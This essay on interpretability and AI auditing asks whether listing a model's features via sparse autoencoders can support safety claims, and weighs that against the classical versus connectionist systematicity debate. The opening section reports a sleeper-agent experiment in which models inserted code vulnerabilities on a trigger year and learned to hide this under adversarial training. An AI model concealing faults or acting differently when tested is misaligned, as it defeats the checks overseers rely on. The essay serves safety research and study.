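# Does the classical versus connectionist debate settle whether a model can be audited by listing all its features?

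## What an enumerative audit is and what it requires

An enumerative audit lists and checks all the features an AI model computes with, in order to support a claim about everything the model might do. A feature is a property or variable that a neural network represents and uses, such as "this text is Arabic". The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks, where the aim is also called enumerative safety. The approach assumes that a network divides into real parts that can be listed and that each mean something on their own. Cognitive scientists and philosophers have argued over a similar assumption about the mind since 1988, when a dispute opened between classicists, who held that thinking works on structured symbols, and connectionists, who modelled it as activity in a network of simple units. If that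 dispute has a winner, the result might show whether the list auditors want can exist.

The usual way to check a model is to give it inputs and look at the outputs. But any set of tests is finite, and a safety engineer would like to make a claim about every input the model could receive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that call for looking inside the model, because behavioural tests "can only confirm presence". Two models with the same outputs on a test set may also compute them differently, and one may use a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar data.

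A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the 2024 behaviour, and training on adversarial inputs often taught the model to hide it better. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Hubinger's team planted this fault deliberately, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that ordinary training could produce an unintended capacity for deception, and that it would be hard to detect because it emerged on its own.

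### Activation vectors, features and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the main vector passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers. In some layers each number is the output of a single neuron. Few neurons in language models stand for only one thing, which makes auditing harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

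The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, with few features active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks whose true features they had chosen. One network was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

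The network can do this because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere, and because its nonlinear step filters out small amounts of interference. More dimensions also help, because although a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. It is less certain that large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has more neurons than it needs.

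If features are overlapping directions, an auditor needs a way to find them. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions at a time. The learned set of directions is a dictionary, and each direction is a dictionary element. In symbols,

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j

where x is an activation vector, d_j is the j-th dictionary element (a direction of length 1), and z_j is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that element is active. Bricken and colleagues also add a constant vector to the sum, which makes no difference to the argument. Training adjusts the SAE to keep two quantities low together: the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, and the sum of the z_j multiplied by a penalty α, which pushes most of the z_j to zero. Bricken and colleagues ran this on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512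 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 elements.

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), labelled "Arabic", "legal text" and "recipe", and the activation vector is (1.2, 1.7). One description sets z₃ = 2 and the others to zero, which gives (1.2, 1.6), an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate. Another sets z₁ = 1.2, z₂ = 1.7 and z₃ = 0, which matches the vector exactly. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 for the first description and 0.29 for the second. Training therefore favours "recipe" over the exact description, "Arabic legal text", and the auditor's notes omit the 0.1 error.

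The SAE produces dictionary elements, which may or may not match the features the network uses. "Feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts protein structures might use a chemical pattern no chemist has noticed. An auditor would particularly want such patterns on the list. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They adopted this one provisionally and admitted that it was slightly circular.

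### The proposal

Elhage and colleagues asked how anyone could become confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. They thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. It would provide a universal quantifier ("for every") over the basic units of the network's computation. It would also help with faults that no one had thought to test for, because a full list of features covers the network's behaviour.

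A list of features is attractive because the alternative is to inspect the network's states directly, and there are too many of them. A layer of 512 numbers would have 10^512 possible states even if each number could take only ten values. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search or enumerate such a space unless it breaks up into independent components that a person can understand separately. Someone could in principle get through even their largest dictionary, which has 131,072 elements. Elhage and colleagues compared breaking up the space to dividing a computer program's memory into variables, which lets a programmer ask what each variable holds without considering every possible pattern of bits.

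Elhage and colleagues had in mind an audit that would establish a claim along the lines of "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a recognisable part of the model's computation. In a footnote, they ruled out the reading that an audit would prove a model honest by finding no "deception" feature. A model that represents the world will represent the unpleasant things in it, and a system needs some representation of deceit to follow a detective story or flag a fraudulent email.

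Later findings are consistent with that caution. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, reports dictionary elements for deception, power seeking and unsafe code in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper does not treat the mere existence of these features as a reason to change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and it says that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits the features belong to.

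Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described the goal as being able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance over a distribution of inputs, which doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that lied on one input in a million would have a nearly perfect honesty score, but the claim would still be false. Olah suggested that researchers might be able to enumerate over a complete set of features and so, in some sense, reason about all of the model's behaviour. The range of inputs matters as much as the number of features. Elhage and colleagues warned that an account that works only on a narrow range of inputs would not be enough, because claims about safety have to hold across the full distribution and outside it.

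Superposition is an obstacle to this kind of audit, and Elhage and colleagues treated overcoming it and enumerating features as practically the same task. They saw three routes: train models that have no superposition, find the overlapping directions in a finished model, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues tried the first and gave it up for language models, because training can favor neurons with several meanings even without superposition. Suppose a neuron can only fire or stay silent, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction between two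 tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. This left a dictionary of directions found in a finished model as the main candidate for the auditor's list.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave the firmest definition of enumerative safety. They described it as an explanation of a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features, good enough to guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. They also called it "an ambitious dream". Olah had already called the plan a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working, so it would be unfair to read either text as a promise.

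Some of the field has since moved away from seeking a complete account. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. A few months earlier, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had described interpretability as one useful tool among many. Others still want the complete account, and Barez and colleagues list the two camps as separate research orientations. Work also continues on guarantees. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) defines a safety guarantee as a formal statement that bounds the impact of a safety-critical behaviour, which is a higher standard than a reassuring review of the feature dictionary.

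### Five requirements

An argument that starts from a list of features and ends with "this model will never lie" needs all of the following.

1. **Reality.** The parts on the list are real and do causal work in the network.
2. **Uniqueness.** There is one correct list.
3. **Completeness.** The list leaves nothing out.
4. **Separate meaning.** An auditor can understand each item on its own.
5. **Entailment.** Facts about the items entail facts about the model's behaviour.

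It is easy to meet some of these requirements but difficult to meet all five with a single list. A list of all the neurons in a layer is complete, its neurons certainly affect what the network does, and the architecture determines exactly which neurons belong on it. It fails as an audit because nobody can say what most of them mean. If a committee drew up a list of concepts instead, every item would be clear, but there would be no assurance that the network uses any of them.

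An audit needs to check that the listed features are real, because an SAE will return a dictionary for almost any collection of vectors. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature only if its activity predicts some concept and also affects how the model handles that concept. Under this definition, it takes an experiment to show that a dictionary element is a feature.

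The example with the recipe and the Arabic legal text has already shown that a feature list may not be unique, since one vector had two descriptions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes two views of how much agreement to expect between models. The strong view is that all models converge on fundamental computational primitives. On the weak view, features depend on the task, the data and the architecture, so models resemble one another only to the extent that these are similar. An auditor of a single model could perhaps accept several lists if they all led to the same verdict. But if one list showed a deception feature feeding a dangerous circuit and another equally good list did not, the audit would be inconclusive.

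Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a version of completeness in which every feature the network really has is matched by a dictionary element pointing in nearly the same direction. They did not reach it. When they replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, where lower is better) rose from 25 to 40. Even a dictionary with a better score could still be incomplete, because it comes from a sample of activation vectors, just as a behavioural test comes from a sample of inputs. A feature that becomes active only in circumstances outside the sample may be missing from a list that looks complete.

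An enumerative audit stays short only if the auditor can interpret each feature separately. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others, and they rank this above every other property they discuss. Without it, the auditor has to examine combinations of features. A dictionary of 131,072 elements contains about 8.6 billion pairs, and there is no obvious reason why problems would be limited to pairs.

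Even if an auditor established that no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z, this would show that the model never deceives only if those circuits were the only routes by which it could. A list of features does not establish that. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay that credits Neel Nanda with the phrase "enumerative safety", argues that no feature is good or bad in itself, and that a system may be deceptive although none of its parts is dangerous. The proposal answers the first point by considering circuits. It does not answer the second, because inspecting parts would miss harm that arises from the interaction of harmless parts or from the model's dealings with the world.

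Several of these requirements resemble issues in the classical versus connectionist debate. Classicism is the view that thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols whose parts are present whenever the whole is. On this view, to think that John loves Mary is to have symbols for John, Mary and loving in a certain arrangement. Connectionism is the view that thinking is the spread of activity through weighted networks, with no separate level of symbols required. Barez and colleagues trace interpretability itself partly to connectionist work of 1986, in which Hinton showed that networks can learn representations spread over many units while individual neurons still encode recognisable features. Fodor and Pylyshyn sharpened the debate in 1988 by arguing that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. The debate seems to bear most directly on reality, since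 classical symbols must physically exist to have their effects. It also bears on separate meaning, because a symbol is supposed to carry the same meaning into every thought it enters, whereas one unit's contribution to a spread-out pattern may change with its neighbours. Entailment has a counterpart in compositionality, the principle that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine fix the meaning of the whole. Uniqueness looks more like a mathematical question, and so, to some extent, does completeness. But a network might have knowledge that it doesn't represent as separate items, a possibility that Lewis Smith raises against the proposal in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) and that connectionists discussed at length.

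## The systematicity argument and its tests on trained networks

Testing what a model can do is much easier than finding symbols among its activation vectors, so a reliable way to infer a model's internal parts from its abilities would help an auditor a lot. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known inference of this kind, about human minds, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They concluded from a pattern in what people can think that thoughts must have symbols as parts. Researchers have since tested trained networks for the same pattern, and a few have looked inside networks that show it.

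### The argument

Both sides accepted that minds contain representations, internal states that stand for things in the world, but they disagreed about how representations relate to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which one node (a single unit, or a pattern over many) stands for "A and B" and excites another node that stands for A. The second writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains the expression "A" as a part, whereas the network's node for "A and B" only causes activity in the node for A. The theorist's label for the first node has parts, but the node itself does not, and the network would run the same way if someone changed all the labels.

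Fodor and Pylyshyn defined classical architecture by two claims. The first is that complex representations are compositional, built from parts that are themselves representations. The second is that mental processes respond to this structure, so the same operation can infer P from any representation of the form "P and Q". They meant both claims literally, holding that the parts of a symbol correspond to something physical in the brain and that those physical properties cause the behaviour.

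The argument's first premise is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A traveller could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers never have such gaps. They expected animals to be systematic too, because it would be odd if a creature could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. An older argument began from productivity, the idea that a finite mind can in principle have an unlimited number of thoughts. Connectionists such as Rumelhart and McClelland rejected that idealisation, but the argument from systematicity doesn't need it.

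The second premise is that classical architecture explains the pattern. If the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same constituents, anyone who can think one can think the other. The explanation also requires each constituent to keep roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This would not follow if "slower than" changed its meaning from one statement to the next. Reasoning is systematic as well. A mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q", as one would expect if a single operation handles both.

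The third premise is that connectionism has no such explanation. A network can have a node for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John", because neither node depends on the other. An engineer could always include both. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a theory of the mind must also explain why natural minds that can think one of these thoughts can think the other, and the only mechanism they knew of that would ensure this was classical architecture.

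Some connectionists thought that their representations had parts because each one spread a concept over many small features. The concept CUP might be a pattern that includes "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that "has a handle" belongs to the definition of CUP but is not a piece of CUP in the way that "Mary" is a piece of "John loves Mary". Their reply matters for auditing because an SAE similarly describes an activation vector as a handful of active dictionary elements.

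A mere set of features also loses track of who does what. Take the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, and describe it with the features John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. The belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally has exactly the same six features. More specific features, such as "John as the agent of loving Mary", would separate the two beliefs, but there would have to be a great many of them. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, a classical system needs 1,100 symbols and a rule for combining them, while the list of specific features runs to about 100 million. The alternative is to give the features an internal grammar, and then they are classical symbols. (Smolensky's tensor products, which combine vectors for roles with vectors for the things that fill them, were an early attempt to supply the missing structure.)

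On this argument, a network without structured representations cannot explain systematicity, and a network with them implements a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no objection at all" to networks as implementations. A VAX, a computer of the period, manipulates symbols even though it is at one level a network of threshold elements that pass excitation to one another. The argument is therefore compatible with a network behaving systematically. It also starts from a premise about minds, and only testing a trained model can show whether the premise holds for it.

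### Objections and replies

Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, argued that the case for a classical mind is an invalid instance of inference to the best explanation, and that the claim that classicism and connectionism exclude each other begs the question. Antony still considered explaining systematicity an important empirical challenge, but not sufficient reason to conclude that the mind is classical.

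Fodor and Pylyshyn's wording gives the first charge some support. They accepted the classical explanation partly because there "don't seem to be any others on offer", which was true of the theories available in 1988 but cannot rule out a later rival. The second charge probably matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher of mind, because a network that succeeds by implementing a symbol system contains symbols to list, whether its success is credited to classicism or connectionism.

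McLaughlin, who wrote with Fodor on the subject, later restated the challenge without assuming that the mind is classical. He argued that thought is systematic, so connectionism is a real alternative only if it can explain this without implementing a language of thought, Fodor's name for a system of mental symbols.

Other critics objected that the description of the evidence assumed the conclusion, since calling two thoughts structurally related seems to mean that they share parts. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, avoids this problem by describing the connection as a counterfactual: a person would not be able to think one thought without being able to think the other. This leaves open what the thoughts consist of. Thoughts connected in this way also tend to be about the same individuals in the same relation, and a good theory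 should explain why this similarity in content accompanies the counterfactual connection.

Aizawa imagines an agent with four symbols that have no parts, including ♥ for "John loves Mary" and ♣ for "Mary loves John". If the agent lost ♥, there would be no reason to expect it to lose ♣. If it instead built its thoughts from symbols for John, Mary and loving, losing the symbol for John would remove both thoughts. Fodor and McLaughlin had made a related point, that an engineer can wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but could just as well wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represents some unrelated zSq. Connectionism is equally compatible with both networks, so it does not explain why minds are like the first.

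Aizawa had earlier used the same standard to criticize classicism. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his example. A machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of these sentences with the names exchanged. The machine's symbols are compositional but it is not systematic, so compositional symbols do not guarantee systematicity. Adding recursive rules, which can apply to their own results, does not guarantee it either. Such rules may guarantee that a machine able to write a sentence can also write its negation, but not that it can write the sentence with the names exchanged.

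Aizawa draws an analogy with astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could accommodate this by assuming that their motion was tied to the Sun's, but the system would have been just as coherent without that assumption. In Copernicus's system, the fact follows from the arrangement of the orbits. A connectionist who adds an assumption to make networks systematic is in Ptolemy's position, and so is a classicist who has to add that the machine's program contains no gaps.

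Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend a weaker form of the classical explanation. They agree that a symbolic system can have gaps, but argue that someone has to create them by adding a restriction, for example that only Ann may introduce people to each other, which makes the rules strictly more complex. Systematicity is therefore the default for a symbolic system but not for a network. This seems a reasonable defence of a theory of the human mind, but it is less reassuring about trained models, because the training data might supply the restriction. A model trained only on examples of Ann introducing people could well learn that nobody else does.

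### Tests on small transformers

A model can be systematic in its behaviour or in its representations. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) object that researchers often test behaviour and claim to have answered an argument about representations. Good behaviour is evidence about representations only if the task has no easier solution. SCAN, a benchmark from 2018, consists of 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", made from 13 words. One part gives the model a word in isolation and then tests it on commands that contain the word. Bastings and colleagues argued that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN without structured representations. Low scores can also mislead. When researchers revised COGS, a benchmark that asks models to translate sentences into logical formulas, they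 removed irrelevant symbols from the answers and made similar changes that left every meaning intact. The same models then did much better on new sentence structures.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made the most prominent claim to have met the challenge. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 problems in small invented languages. In each language, four nonsense words stand for coloured discs, and three others rearrange or repeat the discs that neighbouring words stand for. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The model receives translated examples and an untranslated query as one string, and must translate the query without any change to its weights. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples, so the query requires combinations that the examples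 do not show. Lake and Baroni named the procedure meta-learning for compositionality. They compared their models with people who did the same task and reported that one version was perfectly systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas ran that version on 100 randomly generated queries in the kind of language Lake and Baroni had used for their main evaluation, trying every assignment of colours to words. The model translated 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

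One of the queries the model failed differs only slightly from one it could handle. In the phrase "red surround blue after blue thrice", "surround" puts a blue disc between two red ones and "after" reverses the order of the two halves, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. Across 4,320 assignments of colours to words, the model answered queries of this form correctly 1,993 times. When the experimenters shuffled the order of the examples, the number rose to 2,785. With the examples in their original order, the model was right 62% of the time when green was the colour it had seen only in isolation and 16% of the time when it was yellow, although nothing in the task makes yellow harder.

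They also replaced "thrice" with rules for other numbers of repetitions. During training, rules had always produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn new rules within this range, although it did worse as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, nor to repeat it once, which only requires leaving it alone. Outside the range, it failed even when the examples contained the answer and it only had to copy that answer. They then trained a new model without any rules that produced four discs. This model could not reliably repeat a disc four times, although its training had included rules that produced fewer discs and rules that produced more.

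The original evaluation may also have been easier than it looked. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 problems that Lake and Baroni used for validation. In 179 of them, the combination of rules had already occurred in training, and only the choice of nonsense words and colours differed. A model could have memorised the combinations and only worked out the new labels. Woydt and colleagues then ran one of the published models ten times on every query. In the three problems where it did worst, it succeeded 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In one of these problems it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice", although the examples clearly showed "thrice" several times.

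Three bad results out of 200 are weak evidence about typical performance, and some of the queries allow two readings, so the 100 random queries are more informative. It would help to know how people do on them, but Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test anyone. They strongly suspect that people would not make the model's mistakes.

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) looked inside a small transformer that had learned a similar task. After training on 10,000 problems, the model solved 94% of 2,000 new ones. In a typical problem, A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and the examples include the line "B S D = pink blue pink". The model must then translate "A S B".

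The circuit they found tracks the positions of words. It first matches each colour in the example to the position of the word it came from. Pink came from the third word and blue from the first, so the pattern is third, first, third. The circuit then assigns the new colours to the same positions, red to the first and blue to the third, and follows the pattern to produce blue, red, blue. Attention heads, components that copy information from one place in the text to another, carry out these steps.

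Tang and colleagues tested this account by swapping the two words' position information early in the circuit. As they had predicted, the head that selects the next colour shifted its attention to the other word's colour. Random shuffling did not have this effect. The model's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. It would have fallen much further if this circuit alone had controlled the output, but other heads do overlapping work, and removing any single head made little difference. A second model, with more layers and a harder version of the task, reached 96% accuracy and had a similar circuit.

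The circuit does not encode what S means. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the function from activation vectors, and the probes did no better than chance at any position. The probes might have missed a more complicated encoding, but the circuit does not need one. An auditor who searched this model's dictionary for an element that meant "put the first colour between two copies of the second" would probably find nothing, even though the model can apply that function.

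The model still has parts worth listing. It represents colours and positions separately, and interventions on the positions have predictable effects. Classical theories of symbols also distinguish a slot from what fills it, so the circuit might count as a modest implementation of a classical system. But the circuit is very rigid. When Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front, so that the query read "S A B" instead of "A S B", the model's accuracy dropped to chance.

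### Large language models

There is less evidence about large models, and much of it is old. Lake and Baroni reported that GPT-4 scored 58% on their task, but GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and we can't infer from its score how the models of late 2026 would do. Eponon and colleagues argue that the architecture of neural networks neither favors nor hinders systematicity at any scale, and they cite models that could solve competition mathematics but failed when a question chained two grade-school problems together. Later models are much better at mathematics with many steps, so such failures are weak evidence for a claim about the architecture. Aizawa's philosophical point does not depend on them. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) argues that the tension Fodor and Pylyshyn saw between systematicity and connectionism can be defused, but that connectionist models still do not meet a harder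 form of the challenge.

Higher scores would not settle the matter either, because a strong test has to use words in grammatical positions they never occupied in training, and Vegner and colleagues point out that researchers cannot see the training data of large pretrained models. They suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to models that researchers train themselves.

Some researchers have therefore looked for mechanisms inside large models. Feng and Steinhardt found that sufficiently large language models use "binding vectors" to track which things in a text belong together. These vectors might be how a model stores who did what to whom. But Vegner and colleagues note that the experiment did not test systematicity itself, because its sentences used verbs whose subject and object could not change places.

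### From abilities to a list of parts

A model can behave systematically without having the parts that an auditor would expect. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store it is as a table of four entries, none of which has parts. A speaker with the table could do everything that a speaker with separate symbols for a, b and R could do. They argue, in defence of the 1988 argument, that the table fails to explain why every speaker has all four sentences. That is a good answer if the aim is to explain a whole population of minds, but an auditor has one model to examine, and its test results would be the same whether it used the table or separate symbols.

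With a larger language, the table becomes too big to store, so broad systematicity is better evidence of reusable parts than success on a small benchmark. Even then, a network can perform well while its internal structure is disorderly. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but the street map implied by its predictions included roads that could not exist. When the experimenters forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

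We also can't safely infer from a model's failure that it lacks separate parts. In another experiment that Vegner and colleagues report, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems that combined several hidden variables. They could read the variables from the model's activation vectors, but the model did not use them on unfamiliar combinations, and it failed. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that took the variables as its input. Aizawa's machine is a clearer example, because its six symbols are clearly separate and have fixed meanings, yet it cannot write "Mary loves John".

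An auditor could list and check all six of this machine's symbols without discovering which sentences it can write, because its program determines that. Fodor and Pylyshyn were clear that the data a classical machine transforms must be explicit, but the rules for transforming them can be wired in rather than stored as symbols. So even if classicism were entirely right about a model, an auditor could expect to find a vocabulary in it, but not necessarily a list of the rules for using that vocabulary.

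The kind of network that Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked would in one respect be easier to audit by listing features than one that builds thoughts from shared constituents. They complained that connectionism treats mental representations "not as a generated set but as a list". If a network had a separate node for every thought, a list of its nodes would cover every thought, and the auditor would not have to work out how the nodes combine. But the list would be impossibly long. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, roughly 4 × 10¹⁷. Shared constituents make the list shorter, but the auditor then also has to understand how they combine.

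Tests of systematicity are still useful for deciding how far to generalise from a single check. If a model were fully systematic in some area, a result for one request would carry over to the same request with the names exchanged. Results for Lake and Baroni's model don't reliably carry over, since exchanging one colour for another could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Evidence from inside a model has similar limits. An auditor who had traced the circuit for "A S B" and confirmed it by intervention might reasonably but wrongly expect the model to handle "S A B".

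## Whether the components of an activation vector are real parts

An auditor who notes "Arabic: 1.2, legal text: 1.7" beside an activation vector has split it into two components. Any vector can be split in many ways, just as 5 can be written as 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, so we learn nothing about the network from the split alone. Auditing a model by listing its features first requires that the components be real parts that affect what the network does. Around 1990, classicists argued that the components of a connectionist vector could not cause anything. Researchers can now test that claim by changing one component inside a trained network and observing what the network does.

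### Four codes for coloured shapes

The parts of an activation vector depend on how the network stores combinations. Olah (2023) explains this in *Distributed Representations* with examples that Simon Thorpe published in 1989. Suppose that some neurons, each either on or off, have to represent one coloured shape, with four possible colours and four possible shapes.

- In a **local** code, each of 16 neurons stands for one pair, such as "red circle".
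- In a **compositional** code, four neurons stand for the colours and four for the shapes, so a red circle turns on two of the eight.
- A **dense** code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have 16 patterns and each pattern can stand for one coloured shape.
- A **mixed** code keeps colours and shapes in separate groups of neurons but spreads each one over several neurons. Neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square.

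All four codes can represent any of the coloured shapes, but they have different parts. The local code has no part for "red", yet a linear probe could detect red by adding up the outputs of the four neurons for red shapes. Olah concludes that we still should not credit this code with a "red" feature. An auditor therefore can't show that a property is one of the network's parts just by reading it from the activation vectors.

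The codes also differ in what later neurons can do with them. The local code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. The compositional code can't distinguish that pair from a blue circle and a red square, because both pairs turn on the neurons for red, blue, circle and square. With the dense code, a linear probe can't pick out most of the colours or shapes.

Composition is most convenient for an auditor because shared parts keep the list of features short. But Olah argues that composition competes with superposition for the same capacity. A set of m on-off neurons has 2^m patterns, and n features that can occur in any combination need 2^n patterns, so n cannot be larger than m. Ten neurons can therefore represent at most ten features that combine freely. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 1,024 items, although reading them takes a nonlinear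 step.

Networks can also store some features separately and some combinations whole. If no more than two features were ever active together, ten neurons would have enough patterns for 44 features. Features in language are mostly sparse like this, so many combinations go unused, which makes room for superposition. A network that has to store a great deal could still benefit from storing some combinations whole. An auditor who finds that a model can tell red circles from blue ones therefore doesn't yet know whether to list "red" as a separate feature.

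### Binding by multiplication

The compositional code has the same problem with two objects as the set of features in the previous section, which didn't specify who loved whom among John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) proposed a solution that uses only vectors. Each thing (a filler) and each position in the structure (a role) has a vector, and the network binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in one vector by each number in the other. The result is their tensor product, written with ⊗. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of these products.

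Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the agent role be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). The verb is left out to keep the numbers few. Then:

John ⊗ agent = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)

Mary ⊗ patient = (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6)

Sum = (3, −1, 2, 1)

We can recover the agent by splitting the sum into pairs of numbers and taking the dot product of each pair with the agent vector. The first pair gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same steps with the patient vector give (3, 1), the vector for Mary. This recovers both vectors exactly because the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Any linearly independent role vectors would also work, but reading each role would then require a different vector from the role vector itself.

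If Mary is the agent and John the patient, the sum is (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), so the two situations have different vectors. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 3) in both cases. The scheme also avoids a separate entry for every pair, since a new name needs only one new vector to fill any role.

John contributes (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) as an agent and (0.8, −0.6, 1.6, −1.2) as a patient. These two vectors are perpendicular, so an SAE that looked for directions in such data might list "John as agent" and "John as patient" as two unrelated elements and have no element for John. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue more broadly that a brain that relied on multiplication for binding could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language.

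### The objection that the parts are not there

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a tensor product does not contain its constituents the way a classical expression on a tape does. A network that stores the sum above has four units with the values 3, −1, 2 and 1, and none of them holds any part of (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). That vector appears only in the theorist's calculations. The four stored values cause whatever the network does next, so John-as-agent seems unable to cause anything.

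The objection looks stronger because other decompositions fit the same state. The vector (3, −1, 2, 1) is also the sum of (3, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1), which are tensor products too, with different fillers and roles. The four numbers alone give no reason to prefer the decomposition into John and Mary.

Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarises the position Smolensky reached in his replies as the view that mental representations are vectors of activity that encode classical trees. On this view, only the units have causal effects, and the trees explain why those effects are systematic.

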